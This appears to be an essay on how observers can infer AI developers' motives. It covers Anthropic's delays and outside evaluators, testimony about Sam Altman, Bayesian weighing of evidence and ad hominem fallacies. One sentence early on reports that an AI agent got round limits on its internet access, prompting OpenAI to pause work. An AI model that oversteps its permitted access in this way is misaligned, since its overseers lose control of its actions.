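In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The six have no access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what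 reviewers could publish.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, and Diario TI reports that Amodei describes its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. People have reason to notice the difference, because in February Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

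OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They also called it “imperative to continue building smarter AI”, so they too have a reason to build that doesn't depend on rivals. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Those releases are consistent with Hassabis's support for common standards, but they aren't evidence that Google has slowed down.

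### Whether the essay is self-serving

Critics of the September essay often point out that Anthropic was about to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but says Anthropic was already winning the race he wanted to slow. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. A delay might have spared Anthropic some pressure from investors, but it would not in itself have made any model safer. Karpf has a better objection to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, which is that supervisors are effective because the government can punish banks, while METR can't punish Anthropic. Amodei partly met this objection in November, when he called for regulators with the power to block training.

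The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel, since established companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin newcomers. It also notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That is a fair reason to ask who should choose and pay the evaluators. The magazine also claims that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion, but according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least that much in building capacity for such work.

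Amodei's proposals partly answer the cartel charge. His rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, although a newcomer would face the cost of complying once it got there. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits. The proposed exemption from competition law is more worrying, because companies allowed to agree to slow down might also agree on other things. The exemption would have to be narrow.

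Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Amodei answers that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches also reports him saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If the embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, the public would depend less on his word.

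Some readers, such as Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accept Amodei's worries as sincere and still find problems with his plan. That seems sensible, since a rule can help Anthropic and also make everyone safer. Supporting limits carried little risk for developers in September, when Trump rejected a slowdown within days. It may become riskier in 2027, because power in Congress is about to shift and calls for restrictions are growing. If a bill that would slow every company has a real chance of passing, the changes each developer's lobbyists request will be a better test than anything its leader has said so far.

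## How to find out what a developer's motives are

An assessor needs to know a developer's motives mainly when deciding how much to blame someone or how far to trust a company. She can't observe motives, so she has to infer them from what people do, write and say. Evidence helps her only if it is more likely under one motive than another. A chief executive who tells a Senate committee that he cares about safety reveals almost nothing about his motives, because he would say so whether he was frightened or greedy.

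### Stronger and weaker evidence

The best evidence is usually a *costly signal*, a sacrifice that someone would make if they had the claimed motive but not otherwise. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares over such agreements, so he may have lost nothing. His refusal is still evidence of his motives because he expected to lose money, and someone who cared mainly about money would probably have signed.

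Such signals mislead when people give up less than they appear to. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Signals also mislead when someone with a different motive would do the same thing. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because its work on safety made this an “ill-advised moment”. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, replied that a delay gives OpenAI more time and supports the story that its technology is enormously powerful. Burry has not shown that this is why OpenAI waited, but if both motives could produce the delay, it is weak evidence for either.

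The next kind of evidence is choices in which profit and principle conflict. Anthropic's refusal to loosen its military limits and its withdrawal of the pledge to pause suggest different motives, but both are harder to interpret than they seem. A leader who thinks the world is safer with her company ahead will treat revenue as a means to safety, so she will often make the same choices as a greedy rival. Outsiders also see only the conflicts that become public.

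Backing a law can be a choice of this kind, depending on the law. In the autumn somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Zvi wrote in *AI #191* that it was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. He thought Anthropic's first attempts to explain itself made matters worse, and that Amodei's later response was better. A company might prefer a weaker bill because it would be cheaper to comply with or because it had a better chance of passing.

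Private records deserve more weight than public statements, since people writing to colleagues have less reason to please the public. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding a catastrophic race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The presentation is good evidence of what Amodei's side worried about at the time, but the account of Brockman's reaction depends on the memory of someone who disagreed with him.

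People also write private messages with an audience in mind, and outsiders see only what somebody leaked or a court released. A mismatch between a developer's private and public conduct is more useful evidence. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* summarises the New Yorker's reporting that Altman called for strict AI laws in 2023 while OpenAI was privately lobbying against European rules. That makes his public support less impressive. But a company can want strict laws and still object to a particular one, so an assessor would need to see what changes OpenAI asked for.

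Consistency over time is better evidence of belief than of motive. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has helped to found two AI companies since then. He may have believed it throughout, but the belief was evidently compatible with very different decisions. Public figures also have a reason to repeat themselves, because changing their minds is embarrassing, and those who do change their minds may do so honestly.

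I would rank the testimony of colleagues last, but by a small margin. Colleagues see how a leader behaves in private, but they have often quarrelled with him, competed with him or depended on him for a job. A good example of a weak kind of evidence can still outweigh a poor example of a strong kind. For instance, a colleague's dated memo can be better evidence than a costly gesture by a billionaire who barely noticed the expense.

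### What colleagues said about Sam Altman

Colleagues have said more about Altman's character than about any other AI leader's. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz profiled him in the New Yorker in April 2026, after spending eighteen months interviewing more than 100 people and obtaining over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Their sources included about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled for the board in 2023. One of his memos lists what he considered a consistent pattern in Altman's behaviour, starting with “Lying”. Techzine reports that Sutskever accused Altman of offering two people the same job and of lying about safety protocols. Tech Brew reports that Amodei wrote in his private notes that “the problem with OpenAI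 is Sam himself”.

Amodei and Sutskever both had reasons to think badly of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that they later left to found rival AI companies. But they wrote these documents while still at OpenAI, so the documents are better evidence than anything either man might say about a competitor now. Even then, they weren't neutral. Amodei led a faction that kept losing arguments to Brockman, and Sutskever was arguing for Altman's dismissal, which encourages people to leave out whatever doesn't fit. After the dismissal, Sutskever said he regretted his part in it and signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return.

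Other colleagues made similar complaints. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, according to an Atlantic article cited by Fortune (2025). Fortune also cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Dario and Daniela Amodei describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Several witnesses are more convincing than one only if they reached their opinions separately. Sutskever testified in a deposition that many of his screenshots came from Murati, so an assessor shouldn't count the two as fully independent.

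Documents can settle some of these disputes. The profile includes an allegation that Altman wrongly told the board a safety panel had approved features of a new model. Helen Toner, then a director, checked this against the paperwork. Her check is stronger evidence than several people's opinions of his character. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's conduct after he returned and might have settled more disputes, but it published no written report. Six people involved told the New Yorker that the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency.

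In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi found the profile mostly fair but thought it framed some incidents to look suspicious. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, disputes the profile's account of how Altman left the firm. According to people on a call after the dismissal, the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception and he answered, “I can't change my personality.” Altman says he doesn't remember saying this, but he doesn't deny it.

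Most of this testimony is about Altman's honesty rather than his motives. Marantz said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compares himself to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Someone might make that comparison out of dread or vanity. Altman also reportedly told a former employee that he is motivated by power, not money. If his accusers are right that he tells different people different things, this remark and any others he makes about his motives are weak evidence of what he wants.

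OpenAI's use of its computing power may be more informative. Four employees told the New Yorker that the team studying how to control superintelligence received only 1% or 2% of it, though OpenAI had promised 20%. OpenAI has since described the promise as covering AI safety research in general rather than that team. It could publish figures for the computing power used in all its safety research, which would show fairly directly how much it was willing to give up for safety.

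### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put several of these people under oath. Musk had given the company $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and Brockman of having “stole a charity” by turning it into a business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. In May an advisory jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because the case was decided on timing, the court made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or on anyone's motives.

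The trial still produced useful evidence, because witnesses under oath can go to prison for lying and the other side's lawyers question them. Murati said that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next “completely the opposite”. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was honest, he said “I believe so”, then changed his answer to “yes”. Engadget found Altman meek and Musk combative. An assessor should give almost no weight to the witnesses' manner, because people are bad at using it to tell whether someone is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled the results of many experiments in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* and found that people got it right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

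Musk's motives are as hard to determine as Altman's. He asked for more than $100 billion in damages and wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, which looks unselfish. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, which would have helped xAI, as OpenAI pointed out. He could have made the same requests whether he wanted to defend a charity or attack a competitor.

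### A worked example

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to combine several pieces of evidence and work out how much each should change her mind. She starts with the odds she would give the first explanation over the second before looking at the evidence. For each piece, she estimates how likely it would be under each explanation, divides the first probability by the second, and multiplies her odds by the result.

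Suppose she wants to know whether concern for safety or commercial advantage governs a developer's decisions, and she starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The developer's leaders warned about AI before they had a company. They have since backed a law that would restrict them and weakened a pledge that was becoming expensive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood if safety governs | Likelihood if commerce governs | Multiply odds by | Odds afterwards |
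|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Backing a law | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 5 to 1 |
| Weakening a costly pledge | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 2.5 to 1 |

Odds of 2.5 to 1 are a probability of about 71%. Suppose there are 1,000 developers of each kind. Of the developers governed by safety, 600 give early warnings, 300 of those also back a law, and 90 of those also weaken the pledge. Of the commercial developers, 150 give early warnings, 60 of those also back a law, and 36 of those also weaken the pledge. So 90 of the 126 developers that match the evidence are governed by safety.

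Backing the law counts for little because both kinds of developer may have reasons to do so. The pledge counts against the developer, though not decisively, because even a company that cares about safety may conclude that pausing alone is a mistake. Other assessors could reasonably choose different numbers. If early warnings only double the odds, the answer falls from 71% to 56%.

Multiplying the numbers like this is correct only if, once we know what governs the developer, one piece of evidence doesn't change how likely the others are. Often it does. A company that has warned of disaster for years would look ridiculous if it opposed every law, whatever its motives, so its support for a law might add no evidence beyond the warnings. The odds would then be 2 to 1. A company might also weaken its pledge and ask for a law because it thinks nobody can pause alone. In that case, if the assessor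 already knows it has asked for a law, she should count the weaker pledge less heavily against it. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Three old interviews in which the same leader gives the same warning are not much better evidence than one. An admirer who started at even odds and multiplied them by four for each interview would reach 64 to 1 and feel about 98% sure from the interviews alone.

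The 71% also depends on the assumption that either safety or commerce governs everything the developer does. It is the chance that the first explanation is true if one of the two must be, not the share of the developer's motivation that comes from safety. Some leaders may care most about power, scientific glory or beating a particular rival. Many probably have mixed motives and choose safety only when it does little harm to the business.

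Suppose the assessor adds this mixed developer as a third possibility and starts by treating all three as equally likely. The mixed developer is as likely as the safety-minded one to have given early warnings (60%) and to back a law (50%), and as likely as the commercial one to weaken an expensive pledge (60%). Given this evidence, the probability of the mixed explanation is about 59%, compared with 29% for safety and 12% for commerce. Safety is still 2.5 times as likely as commerce, but the mixed explanation is now more likely than either. It is usually more useful to ask how large a cost the developer will bear before it puts commerce ahead of safety than to ask which of the two motivates it.

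### Whether the warnings are a plot

Many critics say, without investigating the companies' motives, that their warnings are a plot. Scott Alexander replied to these critics in October 2026 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which describes several versions of the charge. Some critics say that talk of danger advertises how powerful the product is, and others say that it distracts people from harms AI is already doing. The most popular version, according to Alexander, is that the companies want rules that would leave the market to a few large firms. He thinks all of these versions are clearly false.

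He begins with experts who have no AI company to promote. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), puts that share between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording.) He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio began campaigning the same year. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. We would expect the opposite if people worried about AI only to sell it.

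Although these experts are independent of the companies, they may not be independent of one another. Karpf (2026) says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, whose members have discussed superintelligent AI online for many years. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that their warnings are true. This doesn't account for the results of a survey of conference researchers, most of whom have probably never been involved with the movement. Nor does it show that the experts are insincere, since people can sincerely hold a fear they learned from their friends.

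Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had AI companies. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he called for governments to regulate it. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014 and later gave $10 million for safety research. He had already invested in DeepMind, which he said he did to keep an eye on the technology, so Alexander isn't quite right that Musk had no business ventures in AI in 2014.

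This is strong evidence, because none of them could have been protecting a company that didn't exist yet. Anyone who counts it in favour of Amodei, Altman or Musk should count it for all three. It doesn't show what they wanted to do about the danger. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Some people take this as a joke. Alexander takes it as the one time Altman was completely honest, which would mean that Altman's fear and ambition began at the same time.

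The third argument is that the plots would be incredibly dumb, and here the evidence is mixed. Big Technology argues that warnings of extinction invite hearings and limits on data centres just when the companies need to grow, so if they are marketing, they are a massive failure. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He adds that the companies, and especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction, which would be odd if they were trying to spread the idea. (A company might also enjoy its own carefully worded warnings and fear what its employees would say.)

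Investors have been much calmer than voters. Two months before Anthropic's listing, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the possibility of an apocalypse was “surprisingly bullish”. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) points out that the warnings haven't hurt business, since a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also seems worth a huge share of society's resources. Anthropic's listing then went well. A plot to impress investors with such warnings would therefore not have been foolish, although a plot to win over the public with them would have been. But a warning can raise money even if nobody issued it for that purpose.

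Taken together, Alexander's arguments make it very likely that the warnings are sincere, but they don't show that concern for safety is why these people build AI. Someone who thinks a machine might kill everyone has an obvious reason not to build it. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says such a person needs “a damn good reason” to carry on. Fear alone therefore can't explain why they build it. There must be another reason, such as a belief that worse people would build it first, or a wish to be the one who succeeds. Hinton and Amodei seem to share the fear, yet Hinton left the industry while Amodei runs one of its largest companies.

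### When the sceptics accept that the fear is real

The sceptics could therefore make a better argument than the plot by accepting that the leaders mean what they say and arguing that commercial interest still decides what they do about it. Karpf says that Hubinger and others like him really believe their warnings. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun, of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, who also thinks many of these views are "very genuinely held" but says that commercial considerations matter a lot. He points out that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many open-weight models are Chinese, and OpenAI reportedly supports a bill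 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Fear of reckless AI or fear of losing customers could lead someone to support that bill.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes further, suggesting that the industry cultivated a myth of brilliant men making technology beyond anyone else's understanding, and then came to believe it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the leaders want to slow down because the race costs too much for anyone to win. Neither gives direct evidence of what any leader thinks. The dates also count against Prospect's story, at least for Amodei, who was worried before the industry had much of a myth to sell.

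Money can influence who runs the industry without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose that in 2015 twenty talented people were all sincerely afraid of AI. Ten decided to stay away from it, and the other ten decided that careful people should build it. Investors could fund only the second group, and its most successful members now run the leading companies. They are sincere and have old emails to prove it, but we hear from them and not from the first group because they responded to their fear by doing something profitable.

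This seems to me the most plausible version of the sceptics' case, and Alexander's evidence doesn't count against it. Even if it is correct, the leaders may be right, since a profitable conclusion can be true. The assessor would learn more from decisions where acting on the fear would be unprofitable. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example, if safety really was the reason.

### How observers misread motives

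An assessor may also misread good evidence. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story to read. In the first, a vice-president tells the company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can, so they start the programme and the environment suffers. The second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

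This result held up in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known experiments around the world. It tested nearly 8,000 people and found a difference at least as large. Philosophers disagree about whether people are making a mistake or whether the ordinary word "intentionally" partly expresses blame. But the chairman has the same attitude in both versions, and he doesn't aim at either outcome. So when a developer foresees that a release may hurt people and goes ahead anyway, an assessor is likely to feel that the developer meant to hurt them. It is more accurate to say that the developer knew about the danger and accepted it, which may be reason enough to blame it.

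People are also hard on those who do good for selfish reasons. In one of four experiments in *Tainted Altruism*, by George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014), one group read about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter because he was attracted to a woman who worked there. Another group read about a man who helped out at a coffee shop for the same reason. Participants thought the shelter volunteer was less moral, although he had helped the homeless. When participants read both stories, the difference disappeared. Similarly, Tamar Makov and Newman (2016) found that people sometimes preferred a company project that only made money to one that also helped the environment.

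A reader may therefore despise a developer that funds safety research for publicity more than a developer that funds none. The first developer deserves no admiration for its motive, but its research may still protect people. Readers can see this much more easily if they compare the two companies directly, as Newman and Cain's participants compared the two men.

People make a different mistake about their opponents. In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict*, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) studied 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants tended to think that their own side fought mainly out of love for its members and the other side mainly out of hatred. Arguments about AI are much milder, so the effect may be weaker. But a critic who is sure that developers despise the public, or a developer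 who is sure that critics hate technology, could be making the same mistake.

In one of the five studies, offering Americans money for accurate answers about the other party reduced the bias, so some of them could evidently be more accurate when they had a reason to try. An assessor could give herself a similar reason by writing down what she expects a developer to do the next time safety becomes expensive, and later checking whether she was right.

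## When questioning motives is a fallacy

An assessor can be right about a developer's motive and still misuse it. Suppose Amodei argues that governments should test AI models before release, and a critic replies that he only wants to protect his share price. She may be right about him, but she hasn't yet addressed whether governments should test models. Logicians call an argument *ad hominem* (Latin for “to the person”) when it answers a claim by pointing to whoever made it. Such arguments are sometimes good reasoning, though textbooks often list them as fallacies.

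### Ways of attacking the speaker

The *abusive* form attacks the speaker's character. Fortune (2026) reports that during Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, defence secretary Pete Hegseth called Amodei “an ideological lunatic” and one of his undersecretaries called Amodei a liar with a “God-complex”. The word “lunatic” has no bearing on how the military should use AI, though “liar” might if the undersecretary could name a lie that people had relied on.

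The *circumstantial* form points to the speaker's interests or bias. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears “conveniently crush his competition”. The word “conveniently” suggests a motive that the writer doesn't have to state or defend.

A third form accuses the speaker of *inconsistency*. In September 2026 David Sacks said that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he wanted Amodei to explain how Anthropic could make AI safe or let someone else lead it. It is fair to ask Amodei to justify his choices, but the apparent inconsistency would not be a good reason to think AI is safe, because people sometimes do things they rightly believe are dangerous. It is also unclear how replacing him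 would help if the company kept building the same models.

Finally, a critic can *poison the well* by discrediting a speaker in advance. The phrase goes back to John Henry Newman, a Catholic convert whom the novelist Charles Kingsley accused in 1864 of caring little for truth. Newman complained that readers who believed Kingsley would distrust whatever Newman said next, including his denial. Someone who says every statement from an AI company is marketing puts its staff in the same position.

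Douglas Walton, a Canadian logician, sorts these attacks a little differently in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998). He treats bias as a separate type and uses “circumstantial” for charges of inconsistency. He thinks each type can be reasonable or fallacious, depending on the discussion. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers, “But you smoke.” The child may reasonably wonder how seriously the parent takes the advice, but would be foolish to conclude that smoking is healthy.

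### Bentham and Lewis

Jeremy Bentham collected bad arguments that politicians use against reform in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). One of them, which he calls the imputation of bad motive, is to attack a measure by saying that its author has bad reasons for proposing it. Bentham objects that motives are hidden, and that it would be absurd to reject a measure that would do good because of its author's motives. He adds that no motive is bad in itself, because every motive is a wish for pleasure or for relief from pain, and any such wish can lead to good or bad acts.

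He also warns that people who yield to personal attacks give power to the people they despise. If you reject whatever a bad man supports, he can make you reject a good measure by praising it. A senator who opposed every rule Anthropic favoured would let Anthropic decide how she voted.

In a 1940s essay, C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. The name comes from Ezekiel Bulver, a character Lewis invented, who learned the habit at age five from his parents' argument. His father was arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied that his father said so because he was a man. Lewis thinks we have to find out whether someone is wrong before we explain the error. If a man says he has plenty of money in the bank, we should first check his arithmetic. Asking whether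 wishful thinking misled him is worthwhile only if the arithmetic is wrong.

Lewis's rule works well for claims about triangles and bank balances, which anyone can check, but it is harder to follow when only the person making the claim has seen the accounts.

### Arguments, testimony and conduct

Samuel Johnson, according to his biographer Boswell, compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it.

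Listeners can examine the reasons in an argument for themselves. Suppose an AI company's lobbyist argues that a bill would make small firms pay for the same tests as large ones, and quotes the clause. Anyone can read the clause, so her salary doesn't affect whether she is right. But if she says that her company's unpublished tests found nothing dangerous, she is giving testimony. Listeners then depend on her honesty and competence, so her salary is a good reason for doubt.

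If the lobbyist would have said the tests went well no matter what they showed, her statement isn't evidence either way, so we shouldn't conclude from it that the tests went badly.

Most public statements mix reasoning with claims that the audience must take on trust. A developer may argue that governments should restrict models that could help someone make a pathogen, and cite an experiment that only its own staff have seen. A critic can accept the reasoning and ask to see the experiment. A speaker with a stake in the outcome may also give sound reasons but leave out evidence on the other side, so her stake is a reason to look for that evidence.

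Sometimes the speaker's conduct is the subject. In 2023, OpenAI's board discussed Altman's honesty when deciding whether he should lead the company. When Birch told hospitals that it was launching early for patients' sake, its real reason determined whether it had told the truth. A critic who raises motives in such a case has not changed the topic, although she still needs evidence.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

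In June 2026, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous AI models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or using fear as a marketing ploy.

Sacks had been making the first accusation for some time. In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, he replied to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that the company was “running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering”. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a “frenzy” of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei responded that Anthropic was committed to speaking honestly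 about AI's risks and benefits, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Because this was only more testimony from Amodei, it was unlikely to satisfy someone who doubted his word.

If Sacks's charge is meant to rebut Anthropic's claim that AI is dangerous, or its arguments for particular laws, the part about motive fails. Whether a model can help a terrorist make a weapon doesn't depend on what Anthropic hopes to gain by saying it can.

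But Sacks also has an argument that doesn't depend on motive. In March 2026 he conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. He still objected that making companies get permission from Washington to release models or sell chips would create “moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome”. If he is right, legislators have a reason to reject such a requirement even if Anthropic's motives are good.

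Amodei answered this argument in August 2026. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the government testing that Anthropic favours would be stricter for the most advanced models. He also said that many people outside the Silicon Valley "bubble" think of regulation as a limit on corporate power. The remark about a bubble explains his critics' opinion by the company they keep, so it would have been a minor case of Bulverism if he had not gone on to give reasons.

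The exemptions are a good reply to the claim that these laws crush start-ups, but they don't answer Sacks's other objections that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily, and that China already has some AI rules that are stricter than those in the United States. The restaurant example shows that regulation can leave plenty of competition, but it doesn't address approval delays, because restaurants don't have to wait for the government to test each new dish.

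In 2023 the investor Bill Gurley raised the same suspicion about OpenAI. He described how Verizon and Comcast had lobbied for laws in Pennsylvania that protected them from new competitors. Fortune (2023) reports that he then showed his audience a news story about Altman asking the Senate for AI regulation. A history like this is a good reason to read any bill the industry likes very carefully, but we can't learn from it what a particular bill contains.

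Sacks has sometimes put his points in the order that Lewis recommends. On a podcast in May 2025, he called the fears about AI legitimate but said that companies had hyped them to a level “there's simply no evidence for”. He then asked why, and suggested an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) presents this as foresight. But Sacks needed to show that the evidence was missing before he raised the question of an agenda, and in the quoted passage he only asserts that it was.

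His opponents make the same mistake. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* begins with a proper reply to the charge about state laws. It finds little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly responsible for them, and notes that OpenAI and Meta had also spoken well of the California law. It then says that his complaint should “ring entirely hollow” because he benefits from government favours himself, and mentions that his investment firm backed a start-up making AI tools for federal contractors. That would be a good reason to doubt Sacks's word on government contracts. But Anthropic might be doing exactly what he says even if he is doing it too. (Hypocrisy may cost a critic the right to blame, which is a different matter from whether the charge is true.)

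### Warnings as advertising

People who call extinction warnings advertising are usually answering the claim that AI might kill everyone. The charge does not refute the published arguments for that claim. It has more force against testimony, such as Hubinger's estimate of the danger. Some readers take that estimate seriously mainly because they assume insiders know something they don't, so they should allow for his position at Anthropic. Even if they ignored him, they would still have to address the warnings of independent scientists such as Hinton.

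*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, shortly before elections and share sales. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are relevant to a charge of insincerity. President Trump went much further and called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. To support that, he would need evidence that the people giving the warnings know them to be false.

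Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, including military AI systems that kill people. Her objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and one can test it by looking at what legislators and newspapers spend their time on. It doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, and she doesn't say that it is.

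The companies' incentives may also lead them to say less about some dangers. Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but later called it a multiplier of output. Ma adds that Altman changed his message in a similar way as both companies headed for stock market listings. They may simply have changed their minds. But anyone who discounts their warnings because of the listings should discount their reassurances for the same reason.

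### Musk's lawsuit and the critics' money

OpenAI claimed that Musk sued it to hurt a competitor. His lawsuit accused the company of betraying its charitable mission, and much of his case rested on emails and founding documents. OpenAI's claim does not refute that evidence, because a charity has the same duties whoever complains. The claim gives more reason to doubt Musk's own memory of what Altman and Brockman promised him, since he owns a rival company, though Altman's memory deserves the same caution. Musk's motive was also relevant to his request that the court remove Altman and Brockman from OpenAI.

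In April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk, accusing him of acting in bad faith to slow the company down. His purpose was part of the accusation, so OpenAI had to discuss and prove it.

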